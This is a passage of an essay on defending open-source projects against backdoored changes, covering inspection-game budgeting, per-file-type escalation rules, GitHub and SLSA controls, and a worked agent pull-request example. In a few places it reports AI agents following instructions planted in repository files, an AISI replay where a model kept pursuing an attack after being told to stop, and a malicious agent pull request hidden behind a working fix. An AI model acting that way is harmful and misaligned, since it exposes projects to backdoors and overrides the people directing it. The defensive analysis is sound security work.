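The second project has more than four times as many changes that nobody checks as the first. Fuzzing alone still appears to work better there if the detection rate counts only application code, because the same 200 runs cover a larger share of a smaller number of application changes.

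If attackers choose file types in the same proportions as everyone else, fuzzing alone would catch 17.4% of attacks in either project. This is slightly more than equal detection would catch, because fuzzing detects more attacks per dollar. Covering both file types would lower the detection rate by about one percentage point in the first project and 3.4 points in the second, a modest loss considering what happens when attackers choose deliberately.

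### An attacker who knows the rule

An attacker who knows that the project only fuzzes will put the backdoor in a supporting file, which lowers the detection rate from 17.4% to zero. Many open-source projects publish their CI configuration, so an attacker may need only a few minutes to find out which checks they run.

Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether somebody is obeying a rule that they have a reason to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s, and the field has since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes versions in which an inspector must divide a fixed budget among several parties.

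*Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) has the model closest to the budget example. A hider puts items in some of several locations, and a seeker who inspects a location finds what is there only with a certain probability, the location's detection rate. With one item and one inspection, the seeker should inspect each location with a probability inversely proportional to its detection rate. If two locations have rates of 0.87 and 0.6, the seeker should inspect the first 41% of the time and the second 59%. The hider then faces a 35.5% chance of detection in either place. Any other split would make one location safer, and the hider would use it.

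The project therefore uses the less reliable test more often, whereas a project that spends its money where detection is cheapest does the opposite. The same pattern appears in the $4,000 plan, where the project checks 27% of supporting changes and 19% of application changes.

The project can equalize detection between application code and supporting files only up to a rate of 60%. That is the share of attacks it detects in supporting files when it inspects all 71 supporting changes, which it can do with a budget of about $14,600. More fuzzing would protect application code better, but a well-informed attacker would keep using supporting files. Bahamondes and Dahan find the same pattern in their game, where a seeker with enough resources always inspects the least reliable locations and equalizes detection among the rest. Their model requires every detection rate to be above zero. If one type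 of file has no working check, attackers can hide there safely however the project divides its money, so the project should first pay for a check that works on those files.

A file's type only roughly indicates whether a test can detect a change to it. The project's fuzz targets don't reach some application code, and an attacker can choose to change that code too. For budgeting, this code belongs in the same category as build scripts.

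One check may also cover several file types. A monitored build, for example, could cover the build script, the fixtures and the generated files. In *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, Bahamondes and Dahan (2024) prove that when checks can overlap like this, choosing the best set of inspections against a given attack strategy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. A project with only a handful of file types and checks can still compare all the combinations.

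### Why some checks should be random

An attacker can also exploit a strict cut-off. If a project always checks the 200 highest-scoring changes, the attacker only has to make a change look ordinary enough to rank 201st. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), a paper on prioritizing security alerts, tested an older method that investigates every higher-priority alert before any lower-priority one, and found that restrictions of this kind led to significantly higher losses for the defender.

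The remedy is to choose some changes at random within each file type, including those with low scores. Kokkonis and colleagues similarly suggest running Lily for longer, or in its stricter mode, on a random sample of changes. Random selection makes the score less useful against careless attackers but provides a minimum level of protection against careful ones.

Announcing the policy can also help. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes a game in which an inspector spreads a few visits over a longer period. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule with the right probabilities, the other party obeys the rules while any inspections remain. But this only works if the offender has something to lose. The wfx-loot attacker held credentials for 4,837 accounts, so losing one would hardly have mattered. Random checks would still catch some changes by such an attacker, but would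 probably deter few.

### When detection should be unequal

Detecting all attacks at an equal rate is best only if every missed attack does equal harm. A malicious change to a CI workflow that can read a publishing token may let an attacker into many other projects, while one to a rarely used example program may harm almost nobody.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies a similar problem in hospital records. On a typical workday, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center opened records about 1.8 million times, which set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officials could investigate. The researchers argue that ranking the types of alert by potential harm fails because violators adapt. Their model gives each would-be violator a gain from an undetected violation, a penalty for getting caught and a cost of trying. The auditor picks a randomized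 policy that minimizes the violator's best expected result.

Applied to code changes, the quantity to equalize is the expected loss from an attempted attack, $(1-D) \cdot L$. Suppose that a missed attack through a supporting file costs $20,000 and one through application code still costs $10,000. With the same $4,000 and 71 supporting changes, the results are:

| Plan | Application attacks detected | Supporting-file attacks detected | Expected loss from the attacker's best choice |
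|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing only | 18.7% | 0% | $20,000 |
| Equal detection | 16.5% | 16.5% | About $16,700 |
| Equal expected loss | 11.0% | 55.5% | About $8,900 |

The last plan includes about 118 fuzzing runs and 66 inspections. It nearly halves the worst case compared with equal detection, because the project has few supporting changes and can inspect almost all of them.

This calculation assumes that attackers want whatever hurts the project most. A thief after cloud credentials may not care how many users a backdoor would reach. If the project knows what its likely attackers are after, it should use what they would gain to predict where they will attack, and what it would lose to decide how much an attack there matters.

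### What existing scores can detect

No published score gives the $s$ in these formulas for every kind of file. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that practitioners at an industry meeting knew of no reliable automatic way to detect malicious commits and relied on human review. One compared the task to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

The most widely used scores predict accidental faults. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a severe fault for users. With the baseline model, holding back the riskiest 10% of changes would have caught 27.9% of these faults, and holding back the riskiest half would have caught 84.6%. At Amazon, Kurup and Silyutin (2026) report in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* that their best model finds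 83% of risky changes on average, and that code complexity was a much stronger signal than the number of changed lines. But code complexity has no obvious meaning for a binary fixture, and the stray dot that disabled the XZ sandbox did not make the code more complex.

Meta now uses the Diff Risk Score to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. That is a good result for reliability, although RADAR selects low-risk changes to begin with. Like the success rate of CI runs, the incident rate is weak evidence about backdoors.

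RADAR treats supporting files inconsistently. Its language-model reviewer counts added tests and updates to static resources as signs that a change is safe, and the two malicious XZ fixtures could have passed for either. But RADAR excludes certain configuration files and paths from automatic review of people's changes. It also excludes automated jobs with "test" in their names, so that nobody automates changes to the test infrastructure without human oversight. Changes to open-source code are ineligible too, so RADAR would not have handled XZ.

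*Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest test on supporting files. The tool flags commits based on their circumstances rather than what the code does. These circumstances include the commit's size, whether the author has edited those files before, and whether it touches "sensitive" files, which include many build files and manifests. The tool was tested on 15 repositories with a known malicious commit. Thirteen were infected with the same worm, which altered build files, and another was event-stream. The tool found 8 of the 15. It flagged the commit that added the malicious dependency to event-stream even though it rated the author as trusted.

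Touching a sensitive file was a poor sign of malice on its own. Fourteen of the 15 malicious commits touched one, including six that the tool missed. But so did 76% of the 34 commits it flagged in the web framework Angular.js, which had no known malicious commits. Only 5 of those 34 changed the framework's source code. The tool flagged less than 5% of commits in 99 of 100 ordinary repositories, but its settings were stricter than in the malware test, so the two results can't be combined to judge a single detector.

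The default list of sensitive files matches by extension and omits `.xz`, `.lzma` and `.txt`, so the rule would have ignored both malicious XZ fixtures and the change to `CMakeLists.txt` that disabled the sandbox. A project can extend the list, but somebody has to think of the right file types beforehand.

### Rare attacks and misleading percentages

Malicious changes are so rare that most flagged changes are harmless, even with a good score. Kokkonis and colleagues describe a later model by Ganz and co-workers that also uses commit histories. The model detected 15 of 19 attacks and wrongly flagged 10.75% of harmless changes on average. Many of the attacks were again infections by a single worm. If one change in 10,000 is malicious, a change this model flags has about a 7 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, far below the 2% in the examples above.

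*Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) shows the same problem in a real queue. The method looks for commits that don't match their supposed author's usual style. In a queue of 26,680 commits that included two forgeries, the best version ranked 274 innocent commits above the second forgery. That is only about 1% of the queue, but somebody would have had to examine all 274 before reaching that forgery. A version that used only the code ranked 11,700 innocent commits above even the first forgery.

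The Diff Risk Score is a percentile, so it does not give the probability that a change will cause an incident, let alone that it is malicious. Suppose that one change in 10,000 is malicious and that half of all malicious changes fall in the riskiest 2%. A change in that group then has a 0.25% chance of being malicious, so entering 2% as the probability in the value formula would overstate the benefit of a check eightfold.

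A check can still be worth running when an attack is unlikely. At 7 in 10,000, a $20 fuzzing run with $d$ = 0.87 pays for itself if a missed attack would cost more than about $31,000, and a backdoor in a library as widely used as liblzma could easily cost more than that. The rarity of attacks is a better argument against rejecting a change because of its score than against spending $20 to check it.

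### Estimating detection with planted test cases

The most serious objection to all of this is that nobody knows $d$ for build inspection. There are too few real attacks to measure it from, and the known ones are only those that somebody found.

A project can estimate $d$ by planting test cases. In a private copy of the repository, someone who didn't design the check adds harmless imitations of attacks, such as a build step that opens a fixture it has no reason to read. The project then runs the check and counts how many planted cases the check finds. ROSA did this for application code, using backdoors planted by an outside researcher. If the check finds 18 of 30 planted cases, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 75%.

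That looks too vague to be useful, but in the budget example it hardly matters:

| True $d$ for build inspection | Equal detection level | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16.9% | 16 |
| 0.6 | 16.5% | 19–20 |
| 0.42 | 15.6% | 26 |
| 0.3 | 14.7% | 35 |

Because few changes are to supporting files, the project can make up for a weaker inspection by inspecting more of those changes. The estimate of $d$ matters more in a project where supporting files make up 30% of changes, since halving $d$ from 0.6 to 0.3 there lowers the level from 14.0% to 9.7%.

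Planting cases is also an easy way to expose a check that doesn't work. If the check finds none of 30 planted cases, it probably detects fewer than 10% of attacks of that kind.

The method measures only attacks the planter thought of, so the result is probably too high for a more inventive attacker. *PRWeaver* (2026) addresses part of this problem for language models that review pull requests. Its 208 planted attacks are spread over several changes, each plausible by itself, and the researchers ran them to confirm that they work. XZ followed the same pattern, with the fixtures arriving a day before the release that activated them. Testing on single bad commits would overestimate how well a check handles such an attack.

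## Escalation rules for each type of file

The best default is to sort changes to supporting files by file type and then use suspicion scores within each type, because this sends each change to a check that can detect what might be wrong with it. A project can also escalate every change to a supporting file, or only those with the highest scores.

### Three designs compared

Escalating every change to a supporting file is the easiest rule to state and the hardest to evade, because neither a good record nor an ordinary-looking edit helps an attacker avoid inspection. A small project may be able to afford this. In the earlier budget example, inspecting all 71 supporting changes would cost $1,775 of the $4,000 budget, but inspecting 300 would cost $7,500.

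People's attention is more limited than money, and if every escalation goes to a person, nearly everything that person sees will be harmless. OpenSourceMalware expects this problem with npm's new restrictions on install scripts, because developers who keep approving scripts to fix broken builds will start approving them by reflex. A rule to escalate everything also doesn't specify which check to use, and a person who opens a binary fixture in a browser may find nothing to read.

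Escalating by score alone keeps the workload fixed, since the project can escalate the 20 highest-scoring changes each week. It also covers application code and can take into account circumstances that no list of files captures, such as an account that suddenly becomes active at an unusual hour. But an attacker can lower a score by contributing a useful bug fix or using a trusted account, and reviewers can't tell from a high score which check a change needs.

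Under type-first routing, the file type determines which check a change gets, and the score determines how thorough the check is. A random sample of low-scoring changes is also checked. GitHub already scores changes within a single file type. GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would hold workflow runs in public repositories if it identified them as potentially malicious. A held run starts only after a collaborator with write access approves it in a logged-in web session, so a person can read the workflow before it can access any secrets.

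GitHub has not disclosed the signals, thresholds or expected false-positive rate of its system for holding suspicious Actions runs, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Secrecy makes the system harder to evade, but it also keeps maintainers from knowing how much to trust a run that GitHub didn't hold.

The main objection to type-first routing is that somebody has to sort the files correctly, and file names are a poor guide. `CMakeLists.txt` looks like a text document but controls a build, and the wfx-loot attacker sometimes put the stealer in ordinary shell scripts that CI already ran. Sorting by use is safer. Anything the build or the CI server executes counts as a build script, and a file that fits no category goes to a person. The sorting list needs the same protection as the files on it, because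 an attacker could otherwise edit the list first.

No published study appears to have compared the three designs on real attacks, so the preference for type-first routing is based only on what each check can detect.

### Whether most CI changes need extra scrutiny

Ghaleb concluded in January 2026 that most CI changes by agents may not need extra scrutiny. One argument for this view is that scrutiny takes time. In one of Soualhi and Suleiman's datasets, changing deployment files along with application code added about 13 hours to the median time to merge, more than tripling it.

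Ghaleb measured reliability, not malice, and acknowledges that merge and success rates may not fully capture even correctness.

High merge rates may also reflect light review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests, the same number as in Ghaleb's source data. Projects merged 79% of those for CI tasks and 74% of those for build tasks, compared with 71% overall. These rates don't show whether agents are good at this work or maintainers review it less closely.

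The disagreement is smaller if "scrutiny" means a person's time. Ghaleb also recommends tools that validate CI changes automatically. Such a tool could compare the old and new workflows within seconds and pass an edit that only adds a newer compiler version to the list of versions tested. A person would review the change only if it added a trigger, permission, secret, outside action or new command to the workflow. Every CI change would then get a check designed for workflows, and most might need no human review.

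### The rule for each type

In this table, "practice" marks a rule that a platform or project already applies, "recommended" marks one that a published source proposes, and "inference" marks one that follows from the attacks and tests described so far.

| File type | Escalate when | Check | Evidence that releases it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build script | It adds a command, an input folder, a download or a linked file, or turns off a feature | Build the old and new versions while recording files, commands and connections | The stated purpose accounts for every difference | Inference |
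| Binary fixture | Anyone adds or replaces one | Recreate it, and record which build steps read it | Stored commands produce an identical file, or a bug report explains it; only the expected steps read it | Recommended (stored commands); inference (the rest) |
| Generated file | It changes without its inputs, or exists only in a release | Regenerate it from reviewed inputs | The copies match, or a known tool version explains the difference | Practice in some Linux distributions |
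| Manifest or lockfile | It adds a package, changes a download address, allows an install script or selects a very new version | Compare it with the registry; a person reviews new packages | Addresses and hashes match, the waiting period is over, and the project needs the package | Practice (waiting periods); inference (the rest) |
| CI workflow | It gains a trigger, permission, secret, action or command | An owner reads it before it runs | Every secret has a known use and destination | Recommended (owner review); inference (the rest) |
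| Editor or assistant setting | It starts a command or instructs an assistant | A person reads it as plain text | The project needs each command and instruction | Inference |
| Fuzzing setup | It removes a target, feature or sanitizer | Compare coverage and enabled features before and after | It is the narrowest change that solves a confirmed problem | Inference |

For build scripts, comparing which files the old and new versions open is more useful than just listing every file the script opens. A configure script reads many files for good reasons, so that list would be too long to review. If the new version opens the same 900 files as the old one plus one more, the reviewer has one file to ask about. Foreman recorded access to files, but a full check would also record network connections, and it should run on a machine without valuable credentials.

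Lins and colleagues proposed the rule about stored commands. A damaged file from a real user has no such commands, but someone other than the contributor can confirm that the bug report exists and that the old program fails on the file. These checks show that the file is useful as a test but not that it is harmless, so the project should still record which build steps read it.

Regenerating a file works only if its inputs are sound, so the check must also compare macros, such as the one altered in XZ, with their upstream originals.

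For manifests, an automatic comparison with the registry is usually enough for a new version of a familiar package. A person should review a new package, because the registry's record only confirms that the project would get what the registry offers. According to GitHub, npm version 12 blocks install scripts and packages that come directly from a Git repository or an arbitrary web address unless the user allows them. A person should also review any edit that lifts one of these blocks, even if it adds no package.

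The workflow rule has the most support from existing guidance. GitHub recommends assigning the workflow folder an owner who must approve any change to it. TechRepublic suggests that, before approving a held run, reviewers check who started it, what changed, which permissions it requests, and whether it downloads or runs unfamiliar code.

Since August 2025, administrators have also been able to make workflows fail unless they pin actions to full commit hashes (GitHub, 2025). However, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, doesn't raise alerts about vulnerable actions that a workflow pins by hash. And when GitHub made its checkout action refuse some dangerous configurations in June 2026, workflows that used a supported major-version tag got the protection automatically, while pinned workflows needed an update. A project that requires pinning therefore needs somebody to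 keep the pins current.

OpenSourceMalware reports that Microsoft turned off automatic tasks by default in version 1.109 of Visual Studio Code, which made editor settings somewhat safer. The rule is still worthwhile because developers can turn these tasks back on and some still use older versions. Even a plain English file can be a risk when a coding assistant reads it, because the assistant may follow instructions in the file. A reviewer should read these files on the hosting site's web page, where opening them doesn't run anything.

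The fuzzing rule comes from Jia Tan's request to disable ifunc, when it would have been useful to ask whether a narrower change would solve the problem. OSS-Fuzz stores its build configuration for the project separately, so the project's own file rules don't protect it. At least one other maintainer should therefore be notified of every change to that configuration.

### How platforms enforce the rules

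A written policy does little if one hurried person can ignore it. GitHub has several controls that enforce parts of these rules, but some are not available to public projects.

A project can list owners for certain files and require their approval for changes. One owner's approval is enough even if a file has several owners, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. A newer rule can require approvals from up to 15 teams, each with its own file patterns and minimum number of approvals. For example, a project could require two approvals from a build team for build scripts and one from a security team for workflows. It can also cancel approvals when somebody adds new commits, so that a contributor can't get a harmless version approved and then change it without new approval.

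Push rules can limit who may change certain files by rejecting commits that touch chosen paths or file types, except from people with permission to bypass the rule. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) gives workflow files as an example. Since August 2026, a rule can also have path exceptions. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) describes blocking JAR files (packaged Java programs) everywhere except in the Gradle build tool's folder. But push rules work only in private and internal repositories, so a public project like XZ could not use them. They also wouldn't stop a malicious test fixture in the folder where fixtures belong.

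By default, anyone who can write to a repository can start its workflows. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes a feature in public preview that lets an administrator specify which people, roles and automated tools may start workflows, and which events may trigger them. A trial mode reports what a rule would block before the rule takes effect. These rules could stop someone with an ordinary contributor's stolen token from starting workflows, but not someone with the stolen token of a person allowed to start them.

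GitHub treats its Copilot agent like an outside contributor, so by default workflows don't run on the agent's changes until a person approves them. Waiting for approval slows the agent's work, so GitHub added a setting that removes this requirement (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that the setting may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A project that follows the rules above should keep the approval requirement.

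The person who approves a run should read the scripts that the workflow runs as well as the workflow itself. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to be especially alert to edits in the workflow folder. That advice is good but too narrow, because a change to a test script can also change what runs, even if the workflow that runs the tests is unchanged.

GitHub withholds secrets from workflow runs triggered from forks or by Dependabot. For other runs, a project can put its publishing token in a protected environment, so that a job can't read the token until a designated reviewer approves it. In March, GitHub (2026) announced plans to tie secrets to particular workflows and branches, so that a modified workflow would not receive them. That would have hindered campaigns like GhostAction, whose attackers added new workflows to read existing secrets.

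**Trusted sources for test results.** Anyone with write access can mark a status check as passed, which is presumably how the wfx-loot script could forge results. A project can instead accept results only from a chosen app. This doesn't help if the pull request also changes the workflow that the app runs, so when a pull request changes tests or workflows, the project still needs to run the old versions of them.

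**Waiting periods for new versions.** Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing an update to it (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Security updates skip the wait, because a delay would leave a known vulnerability unpatched. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11, and the University of Cambridge tells its developers to set a three-day wait in the Yarn package manager.

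GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies Dependabot's three-day wait with a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, in most of which a short wait could have kept out the malicious version. Three days is long enough for an attack like the one on axios, which lasted about three hours, but too short for flatmap-stream, which stayed malicious for weeks, or XZ, where 34 days passed before Freund warned the public. GitHub accepts that a wait does little against dormant backdoors or compromised build systems. The wait applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer or agent who installs a package directly needs a limit in the package manager.

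Some coding agents can be set to ask for permission before they edit certain files. It makes sense to protect build scripts, workflows, fuzzing settings and the agent's own configuration this way. The sandbox, not the agent's instructions, should enforce this limit, because in AISI's replay Mythos 5 sometimes continued an attack even when instructed not to.

Projects should also limit what AI reviewers can approve. Since September 2026, an administrator can count Copilot's approval toward the number required to merge a pull request and choose which paths it may approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default. A project that turns it on should exclude supporting files, because Copilot could otherwise give the last approval needed for a build script that another AI system wrote.

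### What SLSA and Scorecard require

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework of security requirements for software producers. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for managing source code:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record how each revision came about |
| 3 | Enforce the organization's technical rules continuously |
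| 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch |

Level 4 treats application code and supporting files the same, so it closes the gap left when a project reviews only C files. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized, so an agent's pull request needs two human reviewers if the agent counts as the uploader. GitHub's rule is weaker. GitHub says it doesn't count the approval of a developer who asked Copilot for the change, but one other approval may be enough.

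A project could meet SLSA Level 4 even if two people approved a binary fixture that neither understood. SLSA requires hosting systems to display changes to text files in readable form, but for other files it only recommends an understandable presentation, such as an image preview or a record of where a binary came from. The requirements also apply to the repository, so they would not have covered the XZ macro, which was only in the release archive.

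OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that rates projects' security practices, has a test for binary artifacts. According to the Open Source Security Foundation's documentation, the test looks for generated executable files, such as compiled Java classes, because reviewers can't read them, but allows generated source code because it is easier to review. Xygeni, a security company, says in *OpenSSF Scorecards* that the test doesn't count other binary content, such as images and videos.

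Scorecard's Binary-Artifacts check would probably have passed the XZ fixtures, because they were compressed data with compiled code hidden inside. A clean result is good evidence that a repository contains no openly stored programs, but it should not be enough to clear a fixture. Scorecard's Fuzzing check is similarly limited. It accepts a project's presence on the OSS-Fuzz list as evidence of fuzzing, so disabling ifunc in XZ's fuzzing builds would not have affected the result.

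### Changes that don't fit one rule

When one pull request changes both code and build files, each part should go through its own check, and the project should merge nothing until every part is cleared. Relying on reviewers to notice the extra risk is unsafe. Soualhi and Suleiman found that people's pull requests got outside review about 73% of the time, whether or not they also changed deployment files. When agents' pull requests also changed deployment files, the review rate was 5.6 percentage points higher in one dataset and 16.3 points lower in the other.

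A maintainer can also ask the author to split the pull request. The pieces are easier to review, but splitting hides how they work together. An attacker may also split a malicious change deliberately, adding a test fixture in March and then, in June, the build line that reads it. Each change could pass a check that considers it alone.

The project can reduce this risk in two ways, though both are inferences. First, it can keep a list of fixtures whose origin nobody has confirmed, and escalate any later change that makes a build script read one. This rule should apply even when the fixture and the later change come from different accounts, because an attacker may use several. Second, it can build each finished release archive under monitoring and compare the result with the previous release, including every supporting file that changed in between. This would catch a backdoor split over ten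 commits if the pieces come together in the build. It would come too late to stop a workflow change from stealing a password, which the thief may have used months earlier, so workflow changes still need a check before their first run.

Routine dependency updates, by contrast, are too numerous to read. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2026) describes GCToolkit, a Microsoft project in which 92 of 578 commits were automatic version updates, 61 of them in the latest 12 months. The project switched from daily checks to one grouped pull request a month for each type of package, but still receives security updates immediately.

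Grouping updates reduces the number of reviews but not the number of new versions. If one of ten grouped updates is malicious, a reviewer who glances at the group and approves it has approved the malicious one too. A program should therefore check every package in the group and list only the exceptions for a person to review: new indirect dependencies, changed download addresses and newly allowed scripts. That list should be short enough to read in most months. SLSA lets an organization exempt a trusted robot from two-party review and gives Dependabot as an example. This exemption is reasonable for the robot's routine version changes if the automatic check stays in place.

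A general coding agent should not get the same exemption. Under SLSA, nobody should be able to influence a trusted robot's identity or code alone. An agent that reads comments and web pages might follow instructions in them, which would defeat the purpose of that condition even if the agent's code stayed the same.

Projects with one maintainer can't follow a two-person rule, and OpenSSF Scorecard accepts that reviewing every change is infeasible for them. GitHub's team-approval rule doesn't work on repositories that belong to an individual. Scorecard advises such projects to recruit more maintainers, but that is how the XZ attacker got in. A new helper can review changes for a long time before receiving permission to merge or publish them.

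Until then, a lone maintainer can rely more on checks that don't need a second person, such as withholding secrets, waiting before adopting new package versions and comparing monitored builds. They can also publish a release candidate a week or two before the release and ask distributions to compare it with the repository. A small project has few supporting changes, so the maintainer may be able to check them all. None of this protects users from the maintainer, so outside rebuilding matters most for these projects.

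### One agent pull request from start to finish

Suppose an agent finds the bug in the date library's `month_days` function, which accepts month 13. The agent opens a pull request with a fix, a new 40-kilobyte binary fixture, and one extra line in the build script. According to the description, the fixture contains malformed months, and the build line includes the fixture in the release archive so that users can run the tests.

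| Part | Check | First result |
|---|---|---|
| `if (in[2] > 12) return -1;` | The old tests and ten minutes of fuzzing | Pass |
| `tests/bad-months.bin` | Recreate the file | The agent supplied no commands |
| `EXTRA_DIST += tests/bad-months.bin` | Compare monitored builds | Only the test and packaging steps read the new file |

The hosting service holds the workflow until Ana, one of the project's two maintainers, has read all three parts. She sees no change to the workflow, the test scripts or the editor settings, so she allows a run without secrets on a temporary machine.

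The program now rejects month 13, and the fuzzer finds nothing unusual. These results clear the C file but have no bearing on the other two parts. The agent's good record doesn't clear them either. In the AISI incident, the malicious pull request also contained a working fix.

In the monitored builds, the compile step did not open the fixture, which supports the agent's account of the build line. If the step had opened it, Ana would have stopped the merge, kept the build record, and asked somebody with security experience to examine the file.

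The agent replies that it made the fixture with a random generator but can't reproduce the file. Jia Tan gave a similar explanation for the first XZ fixtures, though an honest contributor could also have thrown away a generator script. Ana doesn't need to decide which is more likely, because the bug takes only three bytes to demonstrate (the letter M, a colon and the number 13). She asks for a three-byte fixture that she can write herself and compare.

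The agent replaces the file. Because the pull request has changed, the earlier approvals no longer count, and all three checks run again on the final version. Ana and the other maintainer, Ben, approve it. The replacement takes the agent a few minutes and removes 40 kilobytes of data that nobody could explain.

Blanket escalation would also have sent the pull request to a person, who might have approved the larger file after seeing the tests pass. A score-only system might never have escalated it, because the change was small, useful and from an agent with a clean record. The type-first rules required separate evidence for the fixture, however low the pull request scored.
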